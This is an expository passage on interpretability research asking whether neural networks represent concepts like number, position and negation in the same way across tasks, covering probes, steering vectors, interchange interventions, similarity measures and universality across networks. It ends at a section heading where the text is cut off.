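# Universal and domain-specific concepts in neural networks: do position, number and negation recur across tasks?

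## Concepts, tasks and domains inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program gives the wanted outputs, but nobody writes the steps it takes from input to output. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network computes about its input during those steps, and in what form.

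Part of that research asks how general a network's concepts are. A model that handles text and pictures can add two numbers, work out which month comes six months after August, and report how many dogs a photograph shows. All of these tasks involve number. The model could use one representation of number for all of them or a separate one for each, and its answers alone would not be enough to tell which. Position and negation are involved in just as wide a range of tasks. Other concepts seem confined to one subject, such as zugzwang in chess, where a player is worse off for having to move, or a ko threat in Go, a forcing move made elsewhere so that a forbidden recapture becomes legal. The question is whether a network's internal representations follow this division, with those of number, position and negation recurring across tasks and those of zugzwang and ko threats limited to their own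 game.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and allows for concepts that no human word fits. For experiments, it is more useful to define a concept narrowly, as a property or relation that a network's activations carry and that people can state, such as "the number is 52" or "the sentence is negated". The survey's definition requires only that the meaning be reused, as "financial institution" is in every sentence where "bank" has that sense. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network also stores that meaning in the same way each time.

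### From an input to activations

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the text "The capital of France is", a transformer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. A stack of layers then works on these lists. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their result to what was there before. Barez and colleagues write this, with a rescaling step left out, as

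$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list and the sum covers everything that the layers up to layer $\ell$ have written. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

In the example, the list for the last token at first represents little more than the word "is". Attention adds information from "capital" and "France", and later layers process it. After the last layer, the network compares the result with one stored list for each item in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest score. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input. Since every token has its own list, an experimenter also has to specify which token.

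Networks that play board games take a board as input instead of a sentence, and some have a different design. Most of what follows still applies to them because they also compute numbers layer by layer.

### Concepts as directions and subspaces

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 axes, one for each neuron. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for concepts as directions in this space, which can combine all the axes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with cats: an input about a cat lies far along the directions for furriness and pointed ears, among many others, so different cats land close together. The dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ expresses a direction $\phi$ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

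The claim that networks encode concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its classic example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such results can be fragile. One well-known set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

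Some concepts do not fit on a line. The days of the week repeat, with Monday following Sunday, and Engels and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, found that language models arrange them in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which is a simple case of a subspace, several independent directions taken together. These circles refute the strong claim that every concept is a single direction. The weak claim, that some concepts are single directions, has a lot of support but is very hard to refute, so it is more of a working assumption than a tested law.

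A network may well encode more concepts than it has axes, an idea called superposition. If so, the directions that represent them cannot all be at right angles, and any tool that reads or alters one concept will also slightly read or alter others.

### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that takes activations as its input. To test whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers run many sentences through the model, save the activation at each word, label the words, and fit a linear classifier to predict the labels. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the category or something correlated with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical categories may pick up the identity of individual words and get the category right as a by-product. Even a clean result shows only that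 the information is available, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this does not show that the network uses it.

A probe can also fail to find information that a network contains. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone", defined relative to the player whose turn it was, reached 99% in a middle layer. The information about the board was there throughout, but the researchers had first looked for it in terms of colour instead of whose stone it was.

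A steering vector goes further, because it changes what the network does. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, made one for negation. They had a language model write 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". For each pair they subtracted the positive sentence's activation from the negative one's, and then they averaged:

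$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{neg}}_i - h^{\mathrm{pos}}_i\right)$$

The averaging removes what is specific to chapters and evenings. The researchers added a multiple of $d$ to a model's activations while it translated a positive English sentence into Vietnamese. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, this negated the translation and left the rest intact in 98% of test cases. Subtracting $d$ from the activations for negative sentences removed the negation in 88%, while random directions typically had no such effect.

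This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot supply. However, the multiples were 2, 4 or 6, so the intervention was at least twice as large as the average difference that a real "not" makes, and it was applied to every token of the source sentence. The experiment therefore shows what the model responds to, but is weaker evidence of what it ordinarily does. The direction may also contain more than negation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from limited data can pick up other factors that occur alongside the concept. If the negated sentences in a sample were also gloomier than their partners, $d$ would partly reflect that difference in tone.

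An interchange intervention avoids the exaggerated push by using values that the network itself has produced. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied it to questions about months in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Take the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". The second should give June. The experimenter runs the first prompt, takes the part of its activation that supposedly holds the starting month, and puts it in place of the same part while the model is processing the second prompt. If that part really does hold the starting month, the model should now count two months on from October and answer December. In symbols,

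$$h = h_o + R\left(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o\right)$$

where $h_o$ is the activation for the prompt under test, $h_c$ the one for the donor prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the directions that span the subspace. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. The score is the share of trials in which the output matches the prediction. For the starting month it was above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18 and dropped by about 80 points just after it, so the method also gives an idea of where the network uses the month up.

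An optimiser first has to find the subspace. The usual procedure, distributed alignment search, rotates the activation space until it finds directions that change the output as predicted when transplanted. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the steps. A high score is good evidence that the subspace carries the concept in that task, but other parts of the activation may carry it too. If the optimiser runs separately for each task, success in two tasks does not show that they share a subspace. Feucht and colleagues ran it separately, so they needed further experiments to show that.

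With all three of these methods somebody has to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder dispenses with that. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, w_f$$

Here $w_f$ is a dictionary entry, usually called a feature, $z_f$ is its strength for the current input, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. People then name a feature based on which inputs switch it on. A well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues report that when Templeton and colleagues increased its strength in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the bridge.

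The names given to features may be unreliable. Barez and colleagues caution that many features may be illusory or have no causal role, and they count splitting and instability between training runs among the method's failure modes. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders can often do worse than simple linear methods. Splitting, where one concept is spread over several features, makes it especially hard to tell universal concepts from domain-specific ones. If a dictionary has one feature for negation in recipes and another for negation in contracts, the split might come from the dictionary rather than the network.

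### Tasks and domains

A task is a kind of input together with the output the network must produce from it. Solving "17 + 35 =" from typed text and solving it from a photograph of a blackboard are two tasks, because the inputs differ. Both belong to the domain of arithmetic, where a domain is a subject area with its own objects and rules. Chess and Go are two other domains, and each includes many tasks, such as choosing a move or judging which player is ahead.

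McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) use the word "domain" in this way in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They describe chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as three domains in which AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, plays better than people. They used probes to look for human concepts in the chess network only, and they state that their method measures correlation, not causation.

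The distinction between tasks and domains matters because a concept that recurs only within one domain is less general than one that recurs across several. Suppose a network represents a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) in the same way when it picks a move and when it evaluates a position. The concept recurs across tasks, but it is still a chess concept. The borders between domains are partly a matter of choice, though. "Six months after August" can be classed as a calendar question or as arithmetic. A claim that a concept is general is therefore easier to check when it specifies the tasks.

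### Topic-neutrality

Number and negation seem to apply to any subject. Philosophers of logic call this topic-neutrality, and they have tried to define it precisely to explain why "not" and "every" belong to logic while "red" and "horse" do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005) begins with a rough test by Gilbert Ryle. Words are topic-neutral if a foreigner who understood only those words in a paragraph would get no clue to what it was about. But almost any word gives some clue; "was always", for example, shows that the paragraph concerns events in time.

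In *What are Logical Notions?*, a lecture he first gave in 1966, Tarski (1986) proposed that a notion is logical if it stays the same under every permutation of the objects under discussion. A permutation exchanges the objects for one another, one for one.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia uses the letters A to E, sending A to C, C to E, E to D and D to A, and leaving B where it is. The vowels, A and E, become C and D, so "is a vowel" fails the test. Number passes, because the set still has two letters. Negation also passes, because the letters that are not vowels, B, C and D, become B, E and A, which are exactly the letters outside the new set. Order fails, because B comes right after A in the alphabet, but A and B become C and B, and B does not come right after C.

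A notion passes this test only if every permutation leaves it unchanged. Negation passes, as does cardinal number, the number of members in a collection. Tarski found that the only logical properties of a class of individuals are those that concern how many members it has.

Position fails Tarski's test because it needs an order or a space, and an arbitrary permutation destroys both. Tarski's scheme also shows how far position falls short. He took the idea from the geometer Felix Klein, who had classified geometrical notions by the transformations that preserve them. Transformations that keep straight lines straight preserve "between", but the difference between left and right is preserved only if the permitted class is narrowed in another way. So position is general among subjects that have an order or a space, as sentences, pictures and chessboards do. Zugzwang and ko threats need much more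 structure: players, turns, and rules about which moves are legal.

The case for number as a universal concept is weaker than it looks, because the word covers two things. "There are three dogs" uses number as a count. "Three comes after two" treats numbers as objects with a fixed order, and "is a successor of" fails the test just as alphabetical order did. Experiments on addition mostly deal with numbers in the second sense. Whether counts pass also depends on which test one accepts. Many logicians accept Tarski's criterion as necessary, but Bonnay notes in *Logicality and Invariance* that critics say it lets in too much. Solomon Feferman's stricter version keeps negation but excludes cardinal number.

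None of this bears directly on how anything stores a concept. The permutation test considers only what a notion does, not how it is defined. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia defines a new connective so that a sentence with it in front is true when the original sentence is false and water is H₂O. If water is H₂O by necessity, as many philosophers think, the connective agrees with "not" in every possible situation, so it passes the test even though its definition brings in chemistry.

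A network could handle "not" correctly in both a translation and a question about a photograph while using two unrelated directions to represent it. Negation is a general concept, but this network would encode it separately for each task. Researchers also have to choose how unrelated two directions must be to count as separate encodings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. A researcher who accepts only identical directions will find fewer shared concepts in the same data than one who also accepts directions that a rotation can align.

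## Five ways a concept can recur across tasks

A claim that a network has the same concept in two tasks can mean at least five things. The network may carry the same information in both tasks, carry it along the same directions, arrange the concept's values in the same pattern, use the concept to the same effect, or process it with the same parts. Evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The differences show up in an invented network that handles the numbers 1 to 9 in two tasks. In task A, its activation for the number $n$ is $(n, 0)$, so the numbers lie along the horizontal axis. In task B, the activation is $(0, n)$, so they lie along the vertical axis.

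### Shared information

Two tasks share information about a concept if a probe can decode the concept from the activations in each, even if the tasks need different probes. The test is to train one probe per task and try it on new items from that task. In the invented network, a probe that outputs the first coordinate is always right on task A, and one that outputs the second is always right on task B.

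This does not require the network to encode the concept in any particular way. In an invented task C, each number from 1 to 9 has its own axis, so that 1 is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, 2 is $(0, 1, 0, \dots)$ and so on, and tasks A and B use none of these axes. A linear probe with the weights 1 to 9 still recovers every number. But all the numbers are equally far apart in task C, whereas in task A the number 1 is much nearer to 2 than to 9. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a similar result in trained networks, where two representations often support nearly the same accuracy on a task although they are otherwise dissimilar, because both need to contain only the information relevant to the task.

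### Shared coordinates

Two tasks share coordinates if the concept lies along the same directions in both, so that a probe or an intervention made for one works unchanged in the other. The simplest measure is the transfer accuracy of a probe:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f_A(h_i^B)=y_i\right]$$

Here $f_A$ is a probe trained only on task A, $h_i^B$ is the activation for the $i$-th of $n$ test items from task B, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket counts 1 when the probe is right and 0 when it is wrong. In the invented network, the probe from task A outputs 0 for every number in task B, so its transfer accuracy is 0 even though task B's activations contain all the information. Any other value should be compared with the accuracy of guessing and with the accuracy of task B's own probe, which shows how much information could be read from the activations.

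If the concept is a single direction in each task, $u$ in A and $v$ in B, one can also compare the directions themselves by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine for tasks A and B is 0. In a space with thousands of axes, nearly all pairs of random directions have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.3 can be far above chance even though the directions are more than 70 degrees apart.

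For concepts that need several directions there is subspace overlap, which Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, define as

$$\mathrm{Overlap}(A\leftarrow B)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Var}(X_B\,v_{A,i})}{\mathrm{Var}(X_B)}$$

$X_B$ is a table of task B's activations with one row per item, after subtracting the average row. The directions $v_{A,1}$ to $v_{A,k}$ are the first $k$ principal components of task A's activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. The numerator is the variance of task B's activations along these directions, and the denominator is the total variance of task B's activations. The overlap is therefore the share of task B's variance that lies along task A's main directions, and it is 0 in the invented case. It counts all variation, including variation unrelated to the concept, so a low overlap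 does not rule out a shared direction for the concept.

A probe may transfer between tasks even when intervening on the same coordinates has little effect. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found this with the authority of a claim. They gave language models a false claim, stated either firmly ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour, and then asked about it. The models repeated the claim more often when it was stated firmly. The researchers took the direction that separates firm from doubtful claims in prompts about states and applied it to prompts about countries, and then did the reverse. As a probe, the imported direction scored at least 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they used it for an interchange intervention, the largest effect at any layer was 0.014 for one pairing and 0.038 for the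 other, which they consider negligible. However, they edited only one layer at a time. In another of their tasks, a swap at a single layer did less than a series of swaps over eight layers, so a more thorough edit might have had more effect here too.

### Shared geometry

Two tasks share geometry if the concept's values have the same relations to each other in both, even if a rotation or rescaling is needed to line them up. In tasks A and B of the invented network, the distance between any two numbers is the same. For example, 3 and 7 are four units apart in both. A clockwise quarter-turn moves the point $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$, so it moves $(0, n)$ to $(n, 0)$. After that turn, the probe from task A correctly decodes every number in task B.

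With real activations the match is never exact. Procrustes disparity measures what is left over after the best possible alignment:

$$M^2=\min_{s,R,t}\left\lVert sXR+\mathbf{1}t^\top-Y\right\rVert_F^2$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the tables of activations for the two tasks, with the same items in the same order. The number $s$ rescales the activations, the orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates or reflects them, and the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, applies the shift $t$ to every row. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A disparity of 0 means the two patterns are identical apart from shift, rotation, reflection and scale.

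Canonical correlation allows more. It looks for one weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and one of the columns of $Y$ that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\;\mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ turn each item's activations into one number per task, and $\rho_1$ is the correlation between the two resulting columns. Further correlations $\rho_2, \rho_3, \dots$ come from weights whose columns are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers often report the average. Hu and colleagues use a variant called SVCCA, which first reduces each table to its principal components.

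Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is another common measure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. In its linear form, with the average row subtracted from both tables, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. For the invented network one can work out all these measures by hand. In the table below, the disparity is for patterns that have first been scaled to the same overall size.

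| Measure | A and an exact copy | A and B (quarter-turn) | A and C (an axis per number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe from A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cosine between number directions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subspace overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Procrustes disparity | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| First canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

Procrustes disparity, canonical correlation and CKA each have the same value for the exact copy as for the quarter-turn, so none of them distinguishes shared coordinates from shared geometry. CKA depends only on the dot products between items, which form the table $XX^\top$. Rotating the activations replaces $X$ with $XU$, where $U$ is an orthogonal matrix. Since $UU^\top$ is the identity, the new table is $XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has the same limitation when it uses dot products, cosines or distances,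 because it also starts from a table of similarities between items.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because neurons in separately trained networks come in no common order, so a measure that depended on the order would be useless for comparing them. But two tasks in a single network write into the same residual stream, and the later layers read it with the same weights, so the orientation matters a great deal for those layers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that a similarity index stays at 1 under any transformation it is invariant to, while the performance of a network given the transformed activations typically varies greatly. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives an example especially relevant to position, in which shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way destroys the spatial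 structure but does not affect CKA.

Canonical correlation also ignores stretching and shearing, so it is 1 even for task C, where the distances are all wrong. It would still be 1 if someone shuffled the labels so that the activation for 3 counted as 8. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as items. Nine numbers in nine dimensions can therefore never give an informative result with such a measure. The remedy is to use many more items than dimensions.

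A real geometric pattern may have little or no effect on the network's behavior at the layers where it is found. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) looked for a structural break where numbers gain a digit, as between 9 and 10. The break was clearest from layer 16 to layer 27, but edits along the relevant direction there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. Similar edits at layers 5 and 8, where the pattern was still forming, changed it by up to 0.62.

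### Shared causal role

Two tasks share a concept's causal role if changing the concept has the corresponding effect on behaviour in both. To test this, an experimenter runs an interchange intervention in each task, using the subspace found for that task. If replacing "three" with "seven" makes the model add seven in one task and count to the seventh item in the other, the tasks share the causal role, even if the two subspaces differ completely.

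A reused intervention makes a stricter demand, because it also requires shared coordinates. The experimenter finds a subspace in task A and then swaps activations within that subspace while the model performs task B, taking all the activations from task B. The raw success rate is hard to interpret, since interventions may be harder in task B whatever subspace one uses. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, therefore compute a normalised recovery:

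$$\tau_{A\to B}=\frac{\text{reused}-\text{random}}{\text{native}-\text{random}}$$

All three terms are success rates in task B. "Reused" is the rate with the subspace from task A, "native" the rate with task B's own subspace, and "random" the rate with a random subspace of the same dimension. Suppose the native subspace succeeds in 0.80 of trials, the random one in 0.05 and the reused one in 0.45. The recovery is then $(0.45-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)=0.40/0.75$, or about 0.53. A value of 1 means that the reused subspace works as well as the native one, and a value above 1 means that it works better.

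A recovery of 0.53 shows that the coordinates are only partly shared. The experimenter can then fit a rotation on some items and repeat the test on others. If the recovery rises to nearly 1, the concept has the same role in both tasks and the reused intervention failed only because its directions were wrong. Juan and colleagues found roughly this when they compared sums in text with the same sums in images.

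Shih and colleagues separated direction and role in another way, using one task about the colours of things and another about their materials, with no answer words in common. They measured gap closure. Let $p_H$ be how often the model follows a false claim with high authority and $p_L$ how often it follows one with low authority. After a swap in each direction, gap closure is the fall in $p_H$ plus the rise in $p_L$, divided by the original difference, $p_H-p_L$. A score of 1 means the two rates have met, and 2 means they have completely exchanged. On the material task, the native direction closed 57% of the gap, the direction from the colour task 9%, and the best of eight control directions 4%. With that control as the baseline, the normalised recovery is only about 0.08. From material to colour, it is about 0.28, so transfer need not be symmetric.

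They then kept the native direction for materials but inserted values taken from prompts about colours, which closed 68% of the gap. When they broke the link between the values and the authority of the claims they came from, the figure fell to 8%. A value for high authority in one task could therefore act as high authority in the other, as long as it was inserted along the second task's own direction. The average value for high or low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the values may carry over little more than whether authority is high or low.

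### Shared components

Two tasks share components if the same attention heads, neurons or features do the work in both. Researchers call the set of parts that does the work for a task its circuit. They usually find it by estimating how much each part affects the answer and keeping the highest-ranked ones. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, then compares the circuits:

$$J(S_A,S_B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}$$

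This is the number of parts in both circuits $S_A$ and $S_B$ divided by the number in at least one of them.

A high overlap between the parts used for two tasks does not prove that the tasks share a procedure, because some parts seem to be needed for nearly everything. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared a task of working out who receives something in a sentence with a task about coloured objects, and found that 78% of the attention heads were the same. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models, then disabled each circuit and measured the damage to every task. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ranked by one standard method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage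 points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks, belonged to all six circuits, but this does not show that addition and science questions share a concept.

The result also depends on the size of the parts. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage, and unrelated tasks shared almost no neurons. However, a typical neuron circuit for one example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task. The ranking method also matters. At the level of heads and blocks, two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between different tasks under a single method.

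Conversely, a concept can have a shared causal role without shared components. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, such as counting objects, each in a text and a picture version. To correct for chance, they subtracted the overlap of random circuits of the same size and divided by the largest possible difference. The corrected overlap between the circuits for the two versions averaged only 18%. Even so, the researchers could use the components that process the question in the picture version in the text circuit with little loss of performance. The same was true of the components that produce the answer, but not of those that process the picture or text itself. Different components may do the same job in the two versions. Alternatively, the network may have spare components for the job, and the ranking may have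 picked different ones each time, in which case 18% is too low.

The same components can also write one concept in different directions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied relations such as "is the opposite of" in prompts with worked examples. The prompts were either open questions, in English or another language, or multiple choice. The researchers identified the attention heads that push the model towards the right answer and added up their outputs to get a function vector. The same heads drove the answers across formats, but the function vectors for one relation were nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice questions. In one example from Llama-3.1-70B, with the query word "salty", the vector for opposites from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice questions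 raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

Opiełka and colleagues then picked a second set of heads, those whose outputs grouped prompts by relation regardless of format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the vectors came from. Across all the relations, their effects were steadier but smaller. The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any of the four models. The most consistent encoding of a concept may therefore not be what mainly drives the answers.

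### When two tasks have the same answers

Any of these comparisons can mislead if both tasks use the same output words. For example, "How many legs does a dog have?" and "What is 9 minus 5?" both have the answer "4". To give "4" the highest score, the network must move its late activations towards the list of numbers it stores for "4". Those activations would look alike across the two questions even if the computations had nothing in common. "Yes" and "no" cause the same problem for negation, and so do the names of squares for positions on a board.

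One remedy is to remove the output directions. For numbers written digit by digit, Juan and colleagues took the ten stored lists for the digits 0 to 9 and subtracted their average, since anything that raises all ten scores equally does not affect which digit wins. What remains spans at most nine directions. If these are the columns of a matrix $U$, at right angles and of length 1, then

$$h'=h-UU^\top h$$

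is the activation $h$ without the part that sets the digits apart. Any geometry that the tasks still share in $h'$ cannot come from preparing the current digit, though it can come from preparing a later one. In Juan and colleagues' experiment the remaining directions did in fact help to determine the digit after next to be written, that is, the second digit of the answer. Tasks with separate answer words, like the colour and material tasks, avoid the problem from the start.

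### Other controls

Random directions show how much any intervention of the same size would achieve. Completely random directions are a weak control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones with the most variation. Shih and colleagues therefore also drew control directions from differences between real activations. On the colour task, swaps along completely random directions had almost no effect, but the authority direction did only 2.9 times as well as the best control drawn from real activations in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 times as well in OLMo-2-7B.

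Shuffling the labels tests whether a result depends on the concept. The researcher assigns the labels to the wrong items, repeats the whole procedure, and checks whether the result disappears. When Hu and colleagues shuffled which number was which, the average Procrustes disparity between tasks rose from about 0.01 to between 0.08 and 0.27, so the original match depended on the numbers. Shih and colleagues found that adding a second direction to their authority direction more than doubled its effect, even on facts they had not used to find it. But pairs of directions built from shuffled labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts, so although the second direction influenced the answers, there was no evidence that its effect was specific to authority.

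Held-out items guard against a probe or rotation that has merely memorised its examples, but the choice of what to hold out matters. In task C of the invented network, a probe can read the number 7 in new sentences if its training data included 7. Otherwise it fails, because it has not learned the axis for 7. In task A it would still succeed, by extending the line. Holding out whole values of a concept is therefore a harder test than holding out sentences, and a better test of geometry.

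Similarity scores also need a baseline from an untrained network. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured an average CKA of 0.61 between trained language models, lower than the 0.86 between models with random weights.

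## Recurrence across separately trained networks is a different question

Researchers use "universality" for two different findings. A concept is universal across networks if separately trained networks all learn it. It is universal across tasks if one network represents it the same way whatever the task.

A concept can recur across networks without recurring across tasks. Suppose someone trained a hundred copies of the invented network from the last section, and all of them encoded the concept along the same two perpendicular lines, one for task A and one for task B. Any two copies would match perfectly, but in each one a probe trained on task A would fail on task B. Opiełka and colleagues found something close to this in language models, where the encoding of "is the opposite of" in open questions was nearly perpendicular to its encoding in multiple-choice questions.

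A representation can also recur across one network's tasks without recurring across networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learn operations such as adding hours on a clock, and found that networks with the same architecture may learn different sets of representations for the same operation. If one of these networks also learned subtraction and reused its representations, they would recur across its tasks, even though another network might have none of them.

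### Two hypotheses about separate networks

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on circuits in image classifiers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) summarises it as the claim that networks learning related tasks converge to similar internal solutions.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended the idea to networks that learn from different kinds of data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, even if one is trained only on images and another only on text. One of their explanations, listed in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), is that the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations work well for all of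 them, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. This connects the two kinds of universality, but even if it is right, a network could still do all its tasks well while encoding a concept separately for each.

### Clock arithmetic: one algorithm or several

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 9 is 4. Whether separate networks learn the same thing when they learn modular addition has been hard to settle, even though these networks are small enough for researchers to work out most of the computation.

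McCracken and colleagues recount the history. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer places each number on several circles and adds the angles. The circles differ in frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to the top of the clock go round. Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and found another, which they called the pizza. The pizza averages the two positions. If the inputs lie at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average is

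$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha+\cos\beta\\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

On a 12-hour clock, the average of the unit vectors for 2 and 4 points at 3, half their sum, and has length 0.87. The average for 1 and 5 also points at 3, but its length is 0.5, and for 0 and 6 the length is zero. The clock method does not weaken for certain pairs in this way. Zhong and colleagues could produce either method by changing the training settings, and some networks contained both.

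Modular addition is a group operation. Another is doing two reorderings of a list in sequence, which gives a third reordering. *A Toy Model of Universality* reported that networks trained on several groups all used a variant of one algorithm, which represents the group's elements as matrices and multiplies them. The paper called this weak universality because the networks differed in which matrices they learned. Stander and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and instead found circuits based on cosets. On the 12-hour clock, a coset is a set such as 1, 4, 7 and 10, the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

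McCracken and colleagues replied that on modular addition all of these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem allows addition on a 12-hour clock to be done on a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock instead. For 7 + 9, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, or 0 on the 4-hour clock. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4 is 4, which is the sum of 7 and 9 on a 12-hour clock.

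A clock with 59 hours can't be split like this, because 59 is prime. But a neuron with a given frequency still responds to a set of numbers roughly in step with its wave, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Several frequencies together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. The number they counted in clock, pizza and multilayer perceptron networks grew at about that rate.

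McCracken and colleagues claim universality at a fairly high level of description. They compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The clock and the pizza are still different ways of carrying out the algorithm, and networks may differ in which frequencies they use. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the claim extends to all groups, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for reorderings.

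A proof now also supports the matrix account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an idealised form of training for two-layer networks almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, a set of matrices that cannot be broken into smaller blocks. For clock arithmetic, this means one frequency per neuron. The proof establishes what kind of building block to expect, but not that two networks will learn the same ones.

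### Which concepts vision models share

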